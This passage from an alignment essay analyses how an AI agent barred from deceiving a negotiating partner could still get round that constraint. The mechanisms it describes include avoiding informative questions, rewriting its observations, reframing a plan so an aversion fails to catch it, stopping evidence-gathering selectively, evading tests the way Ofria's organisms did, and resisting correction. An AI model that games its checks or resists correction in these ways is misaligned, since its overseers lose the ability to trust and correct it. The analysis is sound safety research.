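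E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

If the agent knows what it would learn from the source, it must already act as though the hard option is the moral one, so it can't gain by avoiding the source.

| What the agent knows, and how it judges its future acts | Value of asking or hearing | Value of staying ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown, acts judged by present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Answer unknown, acts judged by future values | 2 | 1.5 |
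| Answer known to be "cake", acts judged by future values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Source known to say that the hard option is the moral one | 1 | 1.5 |

The mixed case is probably the most relevant to real constraints. A company's compliance officer might tell the negotiating agent that tactics that work suspiciously well are usually deceptive. The officer is connecting deception with effectiveness, which is the least favorable connection for the agent's objective, without identifying which tactics are deceptive or which ones work.

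*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives another example of why the weaker condition is not enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this and earn the reward if the other side wins. Either way, the probability that its reward will depend on white winning is one half, so the expected reward function stays the same. But the agent chooses the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The conditional version rules this out because, if the coin assigns the agent white, the reversal changes the probability that its reward depends on white winning from 1 to 0.

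Another test used simple learning agents in a simulated world of twelve squares. A robot has to learn from a parent whether it should become a banker or a doctor. It can collect money, worth 10 points if banking is right, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is right, and it loses 0.1 with each move. Until it visits a parent, it counts each career as half right. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", but the trained robot avoids them and takes the money. By its own count it scores 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for one move, but by the parents' standard it scores −0.1. A second robot treats the answer its mother would give as correct whether or not it asks her. It takes the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

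The first robot didn't have to reason about its own future values to do this. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the worth of each move by trial and error. So a fairly simple system can learn to avoid asking a question, as long as its reward depends on whether it has asked.

In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The robot takes a detour to hear the mother's answer and then collects the money, earning 9.5. It would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money, but it can't count banking as fully right until she has said so. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable, because the agent can influence what it expects to learn. They call a process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can discover it but not choose it.

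It isn't clear that anyone can build an agent that meets the full condition. Armstrong was unsure how to design one, and thought the conditional version might be too strong to be useful. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They also note that if the process consists of asking a parent, the designers have to define "asking" and "parent". Those definitions depend on the agent's world model, so innocent drift can affect even a safeguard against motivated pull.

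### Rules that depend on belief

Moral philosophers have found a similar problem in rules for people. Some theories say that our duties depend on what we believe about our situation. If we have made a promise, for example, we ought to do what we believe will keep it, even if we are mistaken. Holly Smith argued in 2014 that such theories can't explain why we should ever have to find out more. *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (Swenson 2016) presents her example of a manager, Claire, who has to lay off one employee. Justice requires Claire to lay off whoever she believes is least productive or, if she has no belief about that, whoever she believes joined most recently, which is Max. She will fulfil her duty whether she investigates and lays off whoever she then believes is least productive, or doesn't investigate and lays off Max.

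Smith thinks that Claire's duties don't require her to investigate, even though it seems obvious that she should. Investigating would create a weightier duty, and in Smith's view nobody earns credit for creating one and then fulfilling it. If one friend asks Devon to look after a cat and another asks him to look after a goldfish, and each could easily find someone else, he has no reason to prefer the cat just because that promise would be more serious.

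Swenson replies that laying off the least productive employee is ideal and laying off Max is only second best, so Claire does better if she puts herself in a position to achieve the ideal. Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, uses degrees of belief instead. In his version of the case, laying off the right person scores 0 and laying off the wrong one scores about −1. A manager who thinks Max and a colleague, Mina, are equally likely to be the less productive has an expected score of about −0.5 if she acts now and 0 if she first finds out which of them is.

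Lee-Stronach's answer works because it scores the manager on who really is less productive, not only on what she believes. A constraint that forbids whatever the agent's own model classes as deception has no such standard, so an agent can comply with it perfectly without ever checking whether its model is right.

A cut-off makes this worse. In the negotiation, suppose the agent uses the strict model and thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a bluff would deceive this supplier. Its constraint forbids bluffing when that chance is above 0.5. The best deal is worth 3 with a bluff and 1 without, and the agent can find out whether the supplier is trusting without lowering either value. If it doesn't check, it is allowed to bluff and gets 3. If it does check, there is a 0.4 chance that the supplier turns out to be trusting and it has to settle for 1, so it expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, which is less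 than it gets by not checking.

The agent's beliefs in this example are all honest. It expects its credence after checking to average 0.4, its current value, so the equivalent of Armstrong's condition holds. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an agent's best choice, but his result assumes that the information leaves the agent's options open, and here it can remove one. With a cut-off of 0.1 the incentive reverses, because bluffing is forbidden unless the agent checks, and checking raises its expected deal from 1 to 2.2. Whether an agent has a reason to stay ignorant can therefore depend on whether the constraint permits or forbids an action when the agent is unsure.

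### The delusion box and Hibbard's reply

So far the agent has influenced its beliefs by choosing what to ask. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered agents that can rewrite their observations before receiving them. They used an imagined "delusion box" to stand for any mechanism that allows this. Along with each action, the agent supplies a small program, which the box runs on whatever the environment sends.

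They considered four idealised agents, modelled on AIXI. A reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, uses the box to show itself the goal being achieved, and an agent that seeks correct predictions shows itself something easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn much about the world from a program it wrote itself.

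In the same way, a negotiating agent that counted a bluff as deceptive only when it received a complaint could delete the complaints.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes that an agent should infer a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then calculate utility from that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him knowing how they are.

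In one of Hibbard's worked examples, the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the next value of a variable in the environment. It can either observe the variable or overwrite its own observations. Its expected score is 0.875 if it keeps observing and 0.5, no better than guessing, if it overwrites its observations. Hibbard argues that such agents won't choose to delude themselves because they need precise, accurate estimates of the environment to earn utility. He supports this with two examples, not a general proof.

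Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this also depends on what the utility function refers to. If the utility function gives a high value to the agent's sensor reporting a reward, an agent with a perfect model will still tamper with the sensor.

Hibbard's reply solves the problem of faked observations, but it makes the agent's utility depend on its model. If the model represents the dogs as happy, the agent counts them as happy. A change to the model, or to which part of it the word "dog" refers to, can therefore change how well the agent is doing by its own standards and, if the agent is under a constraint, what it is allowed to do.

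Hibbard rules out one way an agent's objective could pull it towards permissive models. His agent adopts whichever model best explains its past, taking the model's simplicity into account, and gives future payoffs no weight, so w is 0 in the score used earlier. He says explicitly that an agent has to learn its predictive model from its history, not choose it for its predicted payoffs. This is a sensible rule, but it assumes that designers build the agent to follow it. Everitt and colleagues have studied which ways of training a predictive model do so.

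Even an agent that follows the rule can influence the history it learns from. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent that learns from its reward signal whether it is supposed to win or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the truth, that a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to the opposite, that a loss is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. The expected value of a loss is therefore −1/3, so the agent should avoid losing. But suppose it loses and tampers with the signal to make it read 1. Only the second possibility fits that signal, so the agent becomes certain that it was meant to lose and values the loss at 1. It has updated by Bayes' rule, but on evidence it faked. Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent to actions that satisfy a version of conservation of expected ethics.

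The remaining route is through the step that connects words to the model. Hibbard's designers can't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm looks for something in the model that matches it. Hibbard accepts that the match may fail, or change as the agent learns. If two parts of the model match "John Smith's health" about equally well, a small influence could determine which one the algorithm picks. In de Blanc's corridor, the starting point of a search alone determined whether the middle cell was forbidden. *Proper value learning through indifference*, another of Armstrong's posts, suggests that an AI could shift its values just by changing the order in which it processes evidence, and that programmers would find this hard to detect.

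### Whether reality corrects a convenient model

The main objection to this view is that an agent with a distorted model predicts badly and so fails to get what it wants. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), a short follow-up, gives the example of someone who models the pistol on his table as a hair dryer and may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, an agent that wrongly persuades itself that a supplier has accepted its offer will soon be waiting for goods that never arrive. If convenient beliefs interfere this much with the agent's goals, the pull towards them should be self-limiting.

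The objection is strong against false beliefs about facts, but it doesn't apply to an agent that avoids finding out. The robot that kept away from its parents made no mistake about what they would say. The agent that didn't check on the supplier had a well-founded credence of 0.4. Both agents gained by keeping a correct belief from affecting what they were allowed to do.

The objection also barely addresses how an agent classifies its acts. Confusing the pistol with a hair dryer is a factual mistake, because the two do different things when someone pulls the trigger. But two models could predict exactly the same consequences of a bluff and differ only in whether they class it as deception or ordinary bargaining, so no observation could favour one model over the other.

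Suppose the agent gives two models equal credence, the permissive one offers a deal worth 2 more, and w is 1. Under the earlier score, the permissive model starts ahead by 2. If the models disagree about a fact, and each negotiation is 1.1 times as likely under the strict model, the strict model gains ln(1.1), or about 0.095, each time. It takes the lead after 21 negotiations, so experience corrects even a fairly strong pull. If the models disagree only about classification, the strict model gains nothing from negotiations, and the permissive model wins for any w above 0 because the two started with equal credence.

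This is the strongest argument for the view, but it assumes that classification can be separated from prediction, and often the two can't be completely separated. People resent being deceived, and they sue, complain and take their business elsewhere. An agent that doesn't distinguish deception from bargaining will be worse at predicting these reactions. The permissive model in the negotiation does more than relabel the bluff, so it will predict wrongly whenever a supplier's beliefs affect what he does next.

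However, an agent could keep the concept for prediction and use a different one for its constraint. It might correctly predict that the supplier would call the bluff deceptive if he found out, while its constraint used a narrower concept that excluded bluffs. Experience would keep its predictions accurate but wouldn't change the narrower concept.

Designers could tie the constraint to the forecast, so that it forbids whatever the supplier would call deceptive if he knew everything. Whether a bluff is covered would then be a question of fact, and evidence might reveal the agent's mistakes. This seems better than leaving the category open. But the evidence would come mainly from failed bluffs, because a supplier who doesn't discover a bluff won't complain about it. The agent would have to judge its successful bluffs by what it had learned from the failed ones, and it gains most by misjudging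 the successful ones.

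## The view that problem-solving can bypass a constraint without any distorted belief

Innocent drift and motivated pull both concern which world model an agent adopts, and why. Some writers think this leaves out a case in which an agent's beliefs might all be honest, but its way of solving problems might still tend to lead to the forbidden act.

The best-known argument of this kind is Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). Soares had the impression that researchers at large AI companies were suggesting they could simply train an AI not to be deceptive, and he wanted to explain why he expected this to fail. He treats deception as one example of a broader problem.

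### Why an aversion may not hold

The argument starts from the claim that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the world, not about the AI. In the negotiation, training might stop the agent from considering a bluff, but the supplier would still cut his price if he heard one. A general problem-solver is, more or less by definition, good at finding and using such facts.

Suppose the training seems to work, and the agent acquires an aversion to deception, an internal mechanism that detects the beginnings of a deceptive plan and shuts them down. The agent also has general problem-solving techniques, such as simplifying a problem or restating it in another form. None of these is deceptive, and training has rewarded them all on many ordinary tasks. When the aversion blocks a line of thought, the agent still has a problem to solve, so it tries its usual techniques. One of them may restate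 the problem so abstractly that the mechanism no longer detects the deceptive plan. In Soares's words, the agent's compunctions "can fail to bind to the abstractly-represented plan".

The negotiating agent could do this without giving up the strict model. It might treat a round of bargaining as an ordinary optimisation problem by listing the messages it could send, estimating how each would affect the price, and choosing the best sequence. The message about a rival's offer has a large estimated effect, so the agent includes it. The strict model would have identified the message as a bluff, but the list doesn't represent beliefs, and the agent has never had to apply its aversion to lists of numbers. While it plans this way, the agent is in effect using a permissive model, although it hasn't adopted one as its account of the supplier.

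Soares doubts that designers could train this away, because an AI that avoided combining useful techniques in new ways would lose much of what makes it intelligent. It could avoid overtly deceptive thoughts with little loss, since few of its training tasks require them.

Designers might also get no early warning of deception, even though gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a system in small steps. *Truth and Advantage*, a companion piece by Soares, compares preventing deception to keeping an AI from noticing that the Earth is round. The AI gradually learns trigonometry, how shadows work, and where Alexandria and Syene are, which is roughly what Eratosthenes needed to calculate the Earth's circumference. Once it has learned all of these, it can conclude in one step that the Earth is round, and there may never have been a faint version of that belief to catch.

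For the same reason, Soares thinks that good behaviour in a less capable AI is weak evidence of how a more capable one will behave. He points out that few people could bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others directly, but Paul Tibbets still dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

In an extreme version, the agent decides that it isn't clever enough for the task and writes another AI to do it, without giving the new AI its aversion to deception. Leaving something out of a program is not in itself deceptive, so the omission doesn't trigger the agent's aversion.

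### Two ways out, and the replies

Soares sees two ways to solve the problem. Designers could build an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve, so that however hard it thought about deceiving its operators, it would conclude that it shouldn't. Or they could ensure that it never combines its techniques in a way that lets it discover and exploit the usefulness of deception. He thinks that people who expect honesty to be easy are relying on the second approach, and that it requires a much deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than they suppose.

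*Truth and Advantage* splits the latter approach into keeping the AI from noticing the fact and keeping it from using the fact. Noticing is hard to prevent because truths are connected, so an AI that can't reach a truth by one route will find another route. Soares thinks advantages are hard to keep from an AI for similar reasons, though he admits he claims this "without much defense".

This is the weakest step in the argument. Almost any truth is of some use to an agent that wants to predict the world, but whether an advantage is useful to it depends on what else it wants. For example, most people know of lies that would benefit them but don't tell those lies.

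The main objection in the replies to the post, as one commenter states it, is that the AI in Soares's story puts all its intelligence into an engineering task and none into being honest, so the task was bound to override honesty. If the AI also wanted, on reflection and about as strongly, to act with integrity, it would search its plans for subtle ways they might mislead people, and would be glad to find and fix them.

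Another commenter imagines a business run by people with firm moral rules. Someone suggests turning a problem into an abstract search and committing in advance to hire contractors for whatever steps the search produces, so that nobody in the firm does anything immoral. A colleague replies that this is just a way around the rules, and that the firm shouldn't do it unless it can check what the contractors would be asked to do. To object, the colleague needs to care about the rules however someone describes the plan, but doesn't need to be cleverer than the person who proposed it.

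Those who side with Soares reply that punishing deceptive thoughts would probably produce a set of reflexes rather than an agent like the colleague, and that an agent that examined its reflexes might see them as obstacles to its real goals. They also think "don't deceive" is harder to teach than an engineering goal, because it covers a sprawling category of acts and mistakes about edge cases can be serious.

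The first commenter had no reliable method to offer, but saw no reason why the engineering goal must win. For example, an agent that maximises log A + log B, where A is progress on the task and B is honesty, has a reason to preserve both, because the logarithm falls without limit as either quantity approaches zero. This shows that two competing desires can coexist stably. But the agent treats honesty as a goal and would give up a little of it for enough progress, which a constraint is supposed to rule out.

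Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) raised different doubts about a draft. He thought that people who hope to train honest AI mostly want to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not just to penalise deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that shallow training in honest reporting would fail in a similar way, because an AI can understand its own reasoning and still not care about reporting it. Xu also asked why an AI would get past its aversion by such an exotic route rather than a more mundane one. Soares called this a fine question and replied that a mundane route would be easier for an agent to stumble on, but its designers would also be more likely to have found and blocked it during training.

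Soares calls his story fanciful and unlikely. He expects an AI whose thoughts are organised differently to have some other weakness, but he doesn't demonstrate one. A later reviewer counted the post among the most important influences on their view of alignment, but wanted the idea developed with less reliance on stories.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a post that develops the idea, describes a real case from simulated evolution. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that reproduced slowly during the test and sped up afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they sped up at random, so some of them still passed. This happened without any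 thought on the organisms' part, because mutants that passed the test and then reproduced quickly left more descendants.

The post argues that an AI could deceive people in the same way if its designers penalise deceptive thoughts but let it benefit when people are misled. An agent that tries approaches until one works is also running a selection process, which can favour a misleading approach even if the agent never thinks about misleading anyone. This extension is reasonable, but most current AI systems have a concept of deception, which the organisms lacked, so a system that cared about honesty could check the approach that worked before using it.

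### Choosing when to stop looking

An agent can also bias the outcome by deciding how much evidence to collect. Armstrong's agent gained by not asking a question, but an agent might instead keep asking until the answers suit it.

Suppose the negotiating agent starts with its usual credences of 0.8 in the strict model and 0.2 in the permissive one. It updates correctly on everything it observes and gives no weight to payoffs when comparing the models (w = 0). But it keeps gathering evidence while the strict model is ahead. If its credence in the permissive model ever reaches 0.5, the agent treats the tie as enough to adopt that model and stops gathering evidence.

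The chance that this works has a limit, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler can make a small win more likely by leaving when he is ahead, but rarer, larger losses cancel the gain. No rule for when to leave changes the average result if he can't borrow without limit.

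The agent's credence in the permissive model must therefore still average 0.2, no matter when the agent stops. Let q be the probability that the credence reaches 0.5. Those cases contribute 0.5 × q to the average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero, so 0.5 × q ≤ 0.2 and q is at most 0.4.

That is the chance by the agent's own lights, which allow for the possibility that the permissive model is right. If the strict model is true, the evidence will tend to push the agent's credence in the permissive model down, so the credence is no longer a fair game. The odds still are. They start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and each observation multiplies them by

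(probability under the permissive model) / (probability under the strict model)

If the strict model is true, this multiplier averages 1. Weighting each possible multiplier by its probability under the strict model cancels the denominator and leaves the probabilities under the permissive model, which add up to 1. (The average is lower if the permissive model allows something that the strict model rules out.) The average odds therefore can't exceed the starting odds of 0.25. A credence of 0.5 means odds of 1, and if the odds reach 1 with probability q, their average is at least q, so q can't exceed 0.25.

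A simple case meets both limits exactly. Suppose each observation either doubles or halves the odds. The odds double one time in three under the strict model and two times in three under the permissive model. The agent needs two more doublings than halvings. If it can keep observing indefinitely, it is certain to reach that lead when the permissive model is true, and reaches it a quarter of the time when the strict model is true.

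The table covers 1,000 such agents, each facing a separate question. The permissive model is right for 200 of them and the strict model for 800, which matches the agents' starting credences.

| When the agent stops | Adopts the permissive model rightly (of 200) | Adopts it wrongly (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 observations | 157 | 61 |
| After 100 observations | 200 | 0 |
| When the permissive model reaches 0.5 | 200 | 200 |

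The figures are rounded. With a hundred observations the agents make almost no mistakes, so stopping selectively accounts for nearly all of the 200 wrong adoptions in the last row. If observations are free and the deals are worth 3 and 1 as before, the selective agent also has a higher expected value, 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, compared with about 1.4 for an agent that always makes a hundred observations.

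The limits are still reassuring in one respect, because the agent can't guarantee the answer it wants. Some statistical methods do let a researcher guarantee a result. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes I. J. Good's point that a researcher who relies on significance tests is sure to reject a true hypothesis eventually if he keeps sampling and chooses when to stop. Good compared him to a gambler who quits while ahead, and said that a Bayesian can't cheat this way. *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (2022) gives conditions under which this holds, and discusses an onlooker who accepts the investigator's statistical model but starts from different credences. For example, a designer who gave the strict model a credence of 0.95 would put the agent's chance of reaching 0.5 at no more than 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.29.

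Selective stopping doesn't require the agent to hide anything. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) analyses a situation in which one person decides how much evidence to collect, everything collected becomes public, and a second person with conflicting preferences then acts on it. The first person can still influence the second. A University of Southern California news release gives the example of a committee chairperson who calls a vote when opinion is leaning the way the chairperson wants. So a negotiating agent that shared every observation with its overseers, and let them decide which model to use, could still influence their decision by choosing when to stop collecting evidence.

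### Drift, pull or a third kind

Whether these cases count as innocent drift, motivated pull or something else depends on which criterion we use. Three criteria seem reasonable, and they lead to different answers.

We could judge each update by whether the evidence changed the agent's credence by the right amount. By this criterion, selective stopping is innocent drift. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* argues that the decision to stop collecting data doesn't affect how strong the evidence is. The table supports this, because the permissive model is right in 200 of the 400 cases in which the selective agents adopt it, as a credence of 0.5 implies.

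Any fault may lie in how the agent acts on its credence. *Stopping rules Bayesian analysis* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, attributes most trouble of this kind to people who combine Bayesian inference with non-Bayesian decision rules. The negotiating agent does this when it adopts one model outright at a credence of 0.5 and then ignores the even chance that its bluff deceives someone. It would gain less from selective stopping if it needed stronger evidence before relaxing a rule.

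But this criterion is too lenient. It also clears Armstrong's agent, whose beliefs were accurate even as it avoided asking.

Or we could ask why the agent looked where it did and stopped when it did. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, argues that hidden motives can influence the decision to end a search as well as the search itself. He suspects motivated stopping when someone reaches a comfortable conclusion while plenty of evidence is still easy to get, and motivated continuation when someone responds to unwelcome evidence by calling for more that will take a lot of time and effort to get. The negotiating agent does something like both, since it continues while the strict model is ahead and stops once the permissive one catches up.

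People seem to do this too. They are less likely to seek a second medical opinion after good news than after bad, although that might be because serious diagnoses are rare and so harder to believe. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) ran a laboratory experiment to separate what people want to be true from what they think is likely. People stopped gathering evidence sooner when it favoured the conclusion they wanted, according to ScienceDaily's *People's motivations bias how they gather information* (2019).

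We can apply this criterion to an agent by imagining different payoffs while keeping the available evidence the same. If the agent would have stopped at a different point had the two deals been worth the same amount, then what the permissive model would allow has influenced the choice of model. That is motivated pull, even though w is 0. The score used earlier describes how the agent chooses between models once it has its evidence, but here the payoff has its effect before that, by determining how much evidence the agent has. A second agent could stop at the same point for an innocent reason, such as running out of research budget.

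The last possible criterion is whether, across many cases, an agent's changes of model favour permission more often than the evidence does. This criterion clearly detects selective stopping. All 200 of the selective agents' mistakes relax the constraint, whereas the agents that make ten observations wrongly relax it 61 times and wrongly keep it 43 times. The criterion doesn't depend on motives, so it can even be applied to Ofria's organisms, which had none. But it can't classify a single case, and a lopsided pattern may arise without any preference for permission or strictness. If models that leave out beliefs need less computation, an agent that prefers such models for that reason will tend towards permissive ones whatever they permit. Shire and Kim's detector usually became stricter after updates without any motive to do so.

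The cause of the inquiry is the criterion that best fits the definition of motivated pull. By that criterion, selective stopping is pull whenever the payoff determines when the agent stops. The agent needn't stop deliberately, since it could learn by trial and error that stopping at certain moments brings a higher payoff.

The bypass that Soares describes is harder to classify. It resembles pull, because the agent keeps the abstract version of its problem for the good results it gives, and some of those results depend on the plan not triggering the agent's aversion to deception. But the agent doesn't have to change its beliefs about the supplier or about what deception is. If asked whether the bluff was deceptive, it could correctly answer yes. The constraint still covers the bluff, but the agent fails to apply it to the plan it carries out. That is a good reason to count the bypass as a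 third kind of failure, which neither an accurate world model nor a better definition of deception would prevent.

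## Which kinds of AI system are open to which failure

An agent's objective can pull it towards a permissive world model only if the agent's design lets the objective influence the model. Many designs don't, and some give the agent a reason to protect its model from change. Writers may therefore disagree about innocent drift and motivated pull partly because they have different systems in mind.

### One belief, two encodings

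Everitt and colleagues give the most careful account of when the connection exists. They build on Hibbard's proposal that an agent's reward should depend on what it infers about the world using its model, which removes the incentive to use a delusion box. In their version, the agent condenses its observations into a belief state, a list of numbers it uses to make predictions. A reward function maps this list to a score.

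But two models can encode the same belief differently. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for one encoding but given the other will encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world has changed.

In the negotiation, suppose the first number is the probability that a bluff would deceive this supplier, and the constraint forbids bluffing when that number is above 0.5. For a trusting supplier, the old model gives (0.9, 0.1), so the check forbids the bluff. If a new model reverses the order, the check uses 0.1 instead and allows the bluff. It also now forbids bluffing a shrewd supplier, whom no bluff would fool, so the agent can bluff only the suppliers it is likely to deceive.

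Everitt and colleagues point out that the new model could come from further training or from tampering by the agent, and the reversal is the same either way. Unlike the permissive model, the new model represents the supplier's beliefs as well as the old one did. De Blanc's method should handle this case because it ignores labels, but the agent would have to redo the translation every time its model changed.

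### Planning for a future model

If changing an agent's world model can change what it does, the agent might care which model it will have later. According to Everitt and colleagues, whether it does depends on how it plans.

Some agents realistically predict that they will act tomorrow on whatever model they have tomorrow, but they judge the results by the model they have today. To such an agent, a future self with a re-encoded model would be working towards the wrong thing. Claim 8 in the paper is that this agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model, that is, to preserve it as a means to reward. Other agents plan as if today's model will choose all their future actions, even though it won't. Claim 9 is that these agents have no instrumental goal to influence their models.

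Everitt and colleagues derive these claims from diagrams whose arrows represent causes. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For the agent that plans for changes, a path runs from its action to its future model, then to its future action, its future beliefs and its reward. For the agent that ignores changes, no path to reward goes through the future model, so it has no incentive to influence that model. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, which is why Claim 8 uses the word "may".

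Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The model would not be private if the supplier could inspect it. He might then offer better terms to an agent with a strict model, which would give the agent a reason to change its model to get those terms. Claim 9 also assumes that the agent doesn't expect its future selves to treat their models as evidence about the world.

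If the agent can change its reward function too, it can also protect its objective by updating that function whenever its world model changes. This is rebinding, done by the agent for its own reasons. It seems better than preserving the old model because the agent can keep learning, but the agent would still need a good method for rebinding.

So under these assumptions neither agent wants a more permissive model. This is a strong result against motivated pull, but it offers much less protection against innocent drift, because an agent with no reason to influence its model also has no reason to stop honest training from changing what its constraint covers. An agent that plans for changes may resist drift, but it may also resist corrections. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated world in which an agent's reward function mistakenly values rocks, and a user can correct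 it to value diamonds. The agent that plans for changes avoids the user and collects rocks, while the agent that ignores changes gets corrected and collects diamonds. Designers could meet the same resistance if they tried to correct a mistake in how an agent represents consent.

Designers may also choose between these two agents without realising it. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, naturally plan for changes, while Q-learning ignores them. SARSA estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, whereas Q-learning uses the best action the agent could take next.

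Claim 9 also allows a failure in which the model doesn't change. If the reward function assigns the wrong reward to some belief states, the agent may aim for those states. The negotiating agent could, for example, steer the conversation into a situation where its check for deception gives the wrong result. Everitt and colleagues think a stable model makes belief states interpretable at least in principle, but designers would still have to interpret them.

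### A penalty and a filter

Everything these agents care about is in their reward. A constraint can be part of that reward or separate from it, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose that, as usual, a deal is worth 3 with a bluff and 1 without, and that the agent holds the strict model but can loosen it before negotiating without losing any reward.

If the constraint is part of the objective, it takes the form of a penalty, K, for deceiving the supplier. Suppose the agent judges all its plans by its current model. Honest bargaining is worth 1 and an open bluff is worth 3 − K. Loosening the model and then bluffing is also worth 3 − K, because the later bluff still counts as deception under the current model. Loosening is therefore better than honest bargaining only when K is below 2, and even then it is no better than bluffing openly.

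If the penalty instead depends on whatever model the agent has when it bluffs, loosening removes the penalty, and the plan is worth 3 however large K is. Naiff and Goel worried about this kind of tampering. When they describe one measure of impact, they assume in a footnote that the agent doesn't tamper with its model to cheat. A designer could justify that assumption by having the agent judge future acts by its current model.

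Now suppose the constraint is a filter outside the objective. It removes every act that the agent's current model classes as deceptive, and the agent picks the most valuable act that remains. The agent can't bluff today, but it can switch to the permissive model, because the switch deceives nobody. Tomorrow the filter will use that model and allow the bluff. This plan is worth 3 and honesty is worth 1, so the agent will loosen its model unless the filter forbids that too.

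This assumes that the agent anticipates its future filter. An agent that ignores changes to itself expects its current filter to block future bluffs, so it sees no benefit in loosening the filter.

| Form of the constraint | Honest deal | Open bluff | Loosen, then bluff | When loosening beats honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, judged by the current model | 1 | 3 − K | 3 − K | only if K is below 2 |
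| Penalty, judged by the model at the time of the bluff | 1 | 3 − K | 3 | always |
| Filter, and the agent anticipates its future filter | 1 | blocked | 3 | always |
| Filter, and the agent assumes its current filter will last | 1 | blocked | expects a block | never |

Penalizing the agent for loosening the model helps less than it might seem. If the penalty is c and the agent expects n similar negotiations, the filtered agent compares 3n − c with n, so it loosens the model whenever c is below 2n. Over a hundred negotiations, only a penalty of 200 or more would deter it.

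The filter is closer than a penalty to what people mean by a constraint, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. But the filter doesn't count the agent's future deceptions against its present choices, which makes loosening the model attractive. Designers could make the penalty unlimited and apply it to every future deception, as judged by the current model. The agent would then have no reason to loosen its model, but it would have to avoid anything with the slightest chance of leading to a deception, and it would have a very strong reason to resist anyone who tried to correct its idea of what deception is.

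A ban on all changes to the agent's world model would stop the agent learning. A narrower ban on changes that make the model more permissive would still rule out honest corrections, such as the discovery that two hardened negotiators don't believe each other's bluffs.

### Six threat models

The table applies these distinctions to six kinds of system. "Either" means that drift or pull would be enough to cause the failure.

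| System | What failure needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A planner with a fixed model | Neither | What the constraint covers can't change, but the planner can find acts that its model misclassifies. |
| A learner trained only to predict | Drift | Payoffs have no part in fitting the model to the data, though they can affect which data it gets. |
| A system whose model and policy train together on reward | Either | Training can favour optimistic models, or fail to preserve the concepts that the constraint uses. |
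| A language-model agent reasoning its way to an action | Neither, though either is enough | The meaning of its terms can shift, it can adopt a convenient reading of a rule, or it can act against what it correctly believes. |
| An agent that edits itself or trains successors | Either | A filtered agent that anticipates its future filter gains by loosening it, and an agent that ignores changes to itself won't resist drift. |
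| An agent whose goals were never aligned | Neither | It breaks the constraint when that pays, however well it understands it. |

Even with a fixed model, an agent can break its constraint by exploiting the model's errors. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, note that an agent may seek out the few states in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Suppose the negotiating agent can choose among 1,000 messages, of which 100 are deceptive, and its model recognises 99 of them. If deceptive messages get the best prices, the best message that the constraint allows is the one the model missed. The model is wrong about only one message in 1,000, but the agent sends that message every time. This isn't motivated pull, because the objective has influenced which act the agent chooses, not which model it holds.

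Designers usually separate world-model learning from policy learning when they train an agent to plan with a learned model. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in systems such as DreamerV3. The agent acts and records what happens, the world model learns to fit the record, and the policy, the part that chooses actions, improves by practising inside the model. The model may also predict reward, but its training does not favour higher predictions, so w is 0 in the earlier score.

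The model still learns only from the actions that the policy takes, so a constraint can cut off the evidence that would keep the model accurate. For example, an agent that obeys a rule against bluffing collects no data about how its bluffs would affect suppliers. Its model of those effects could become quite wrong without making its predictions about honest bargaining any worse.

### When reward shapes the model

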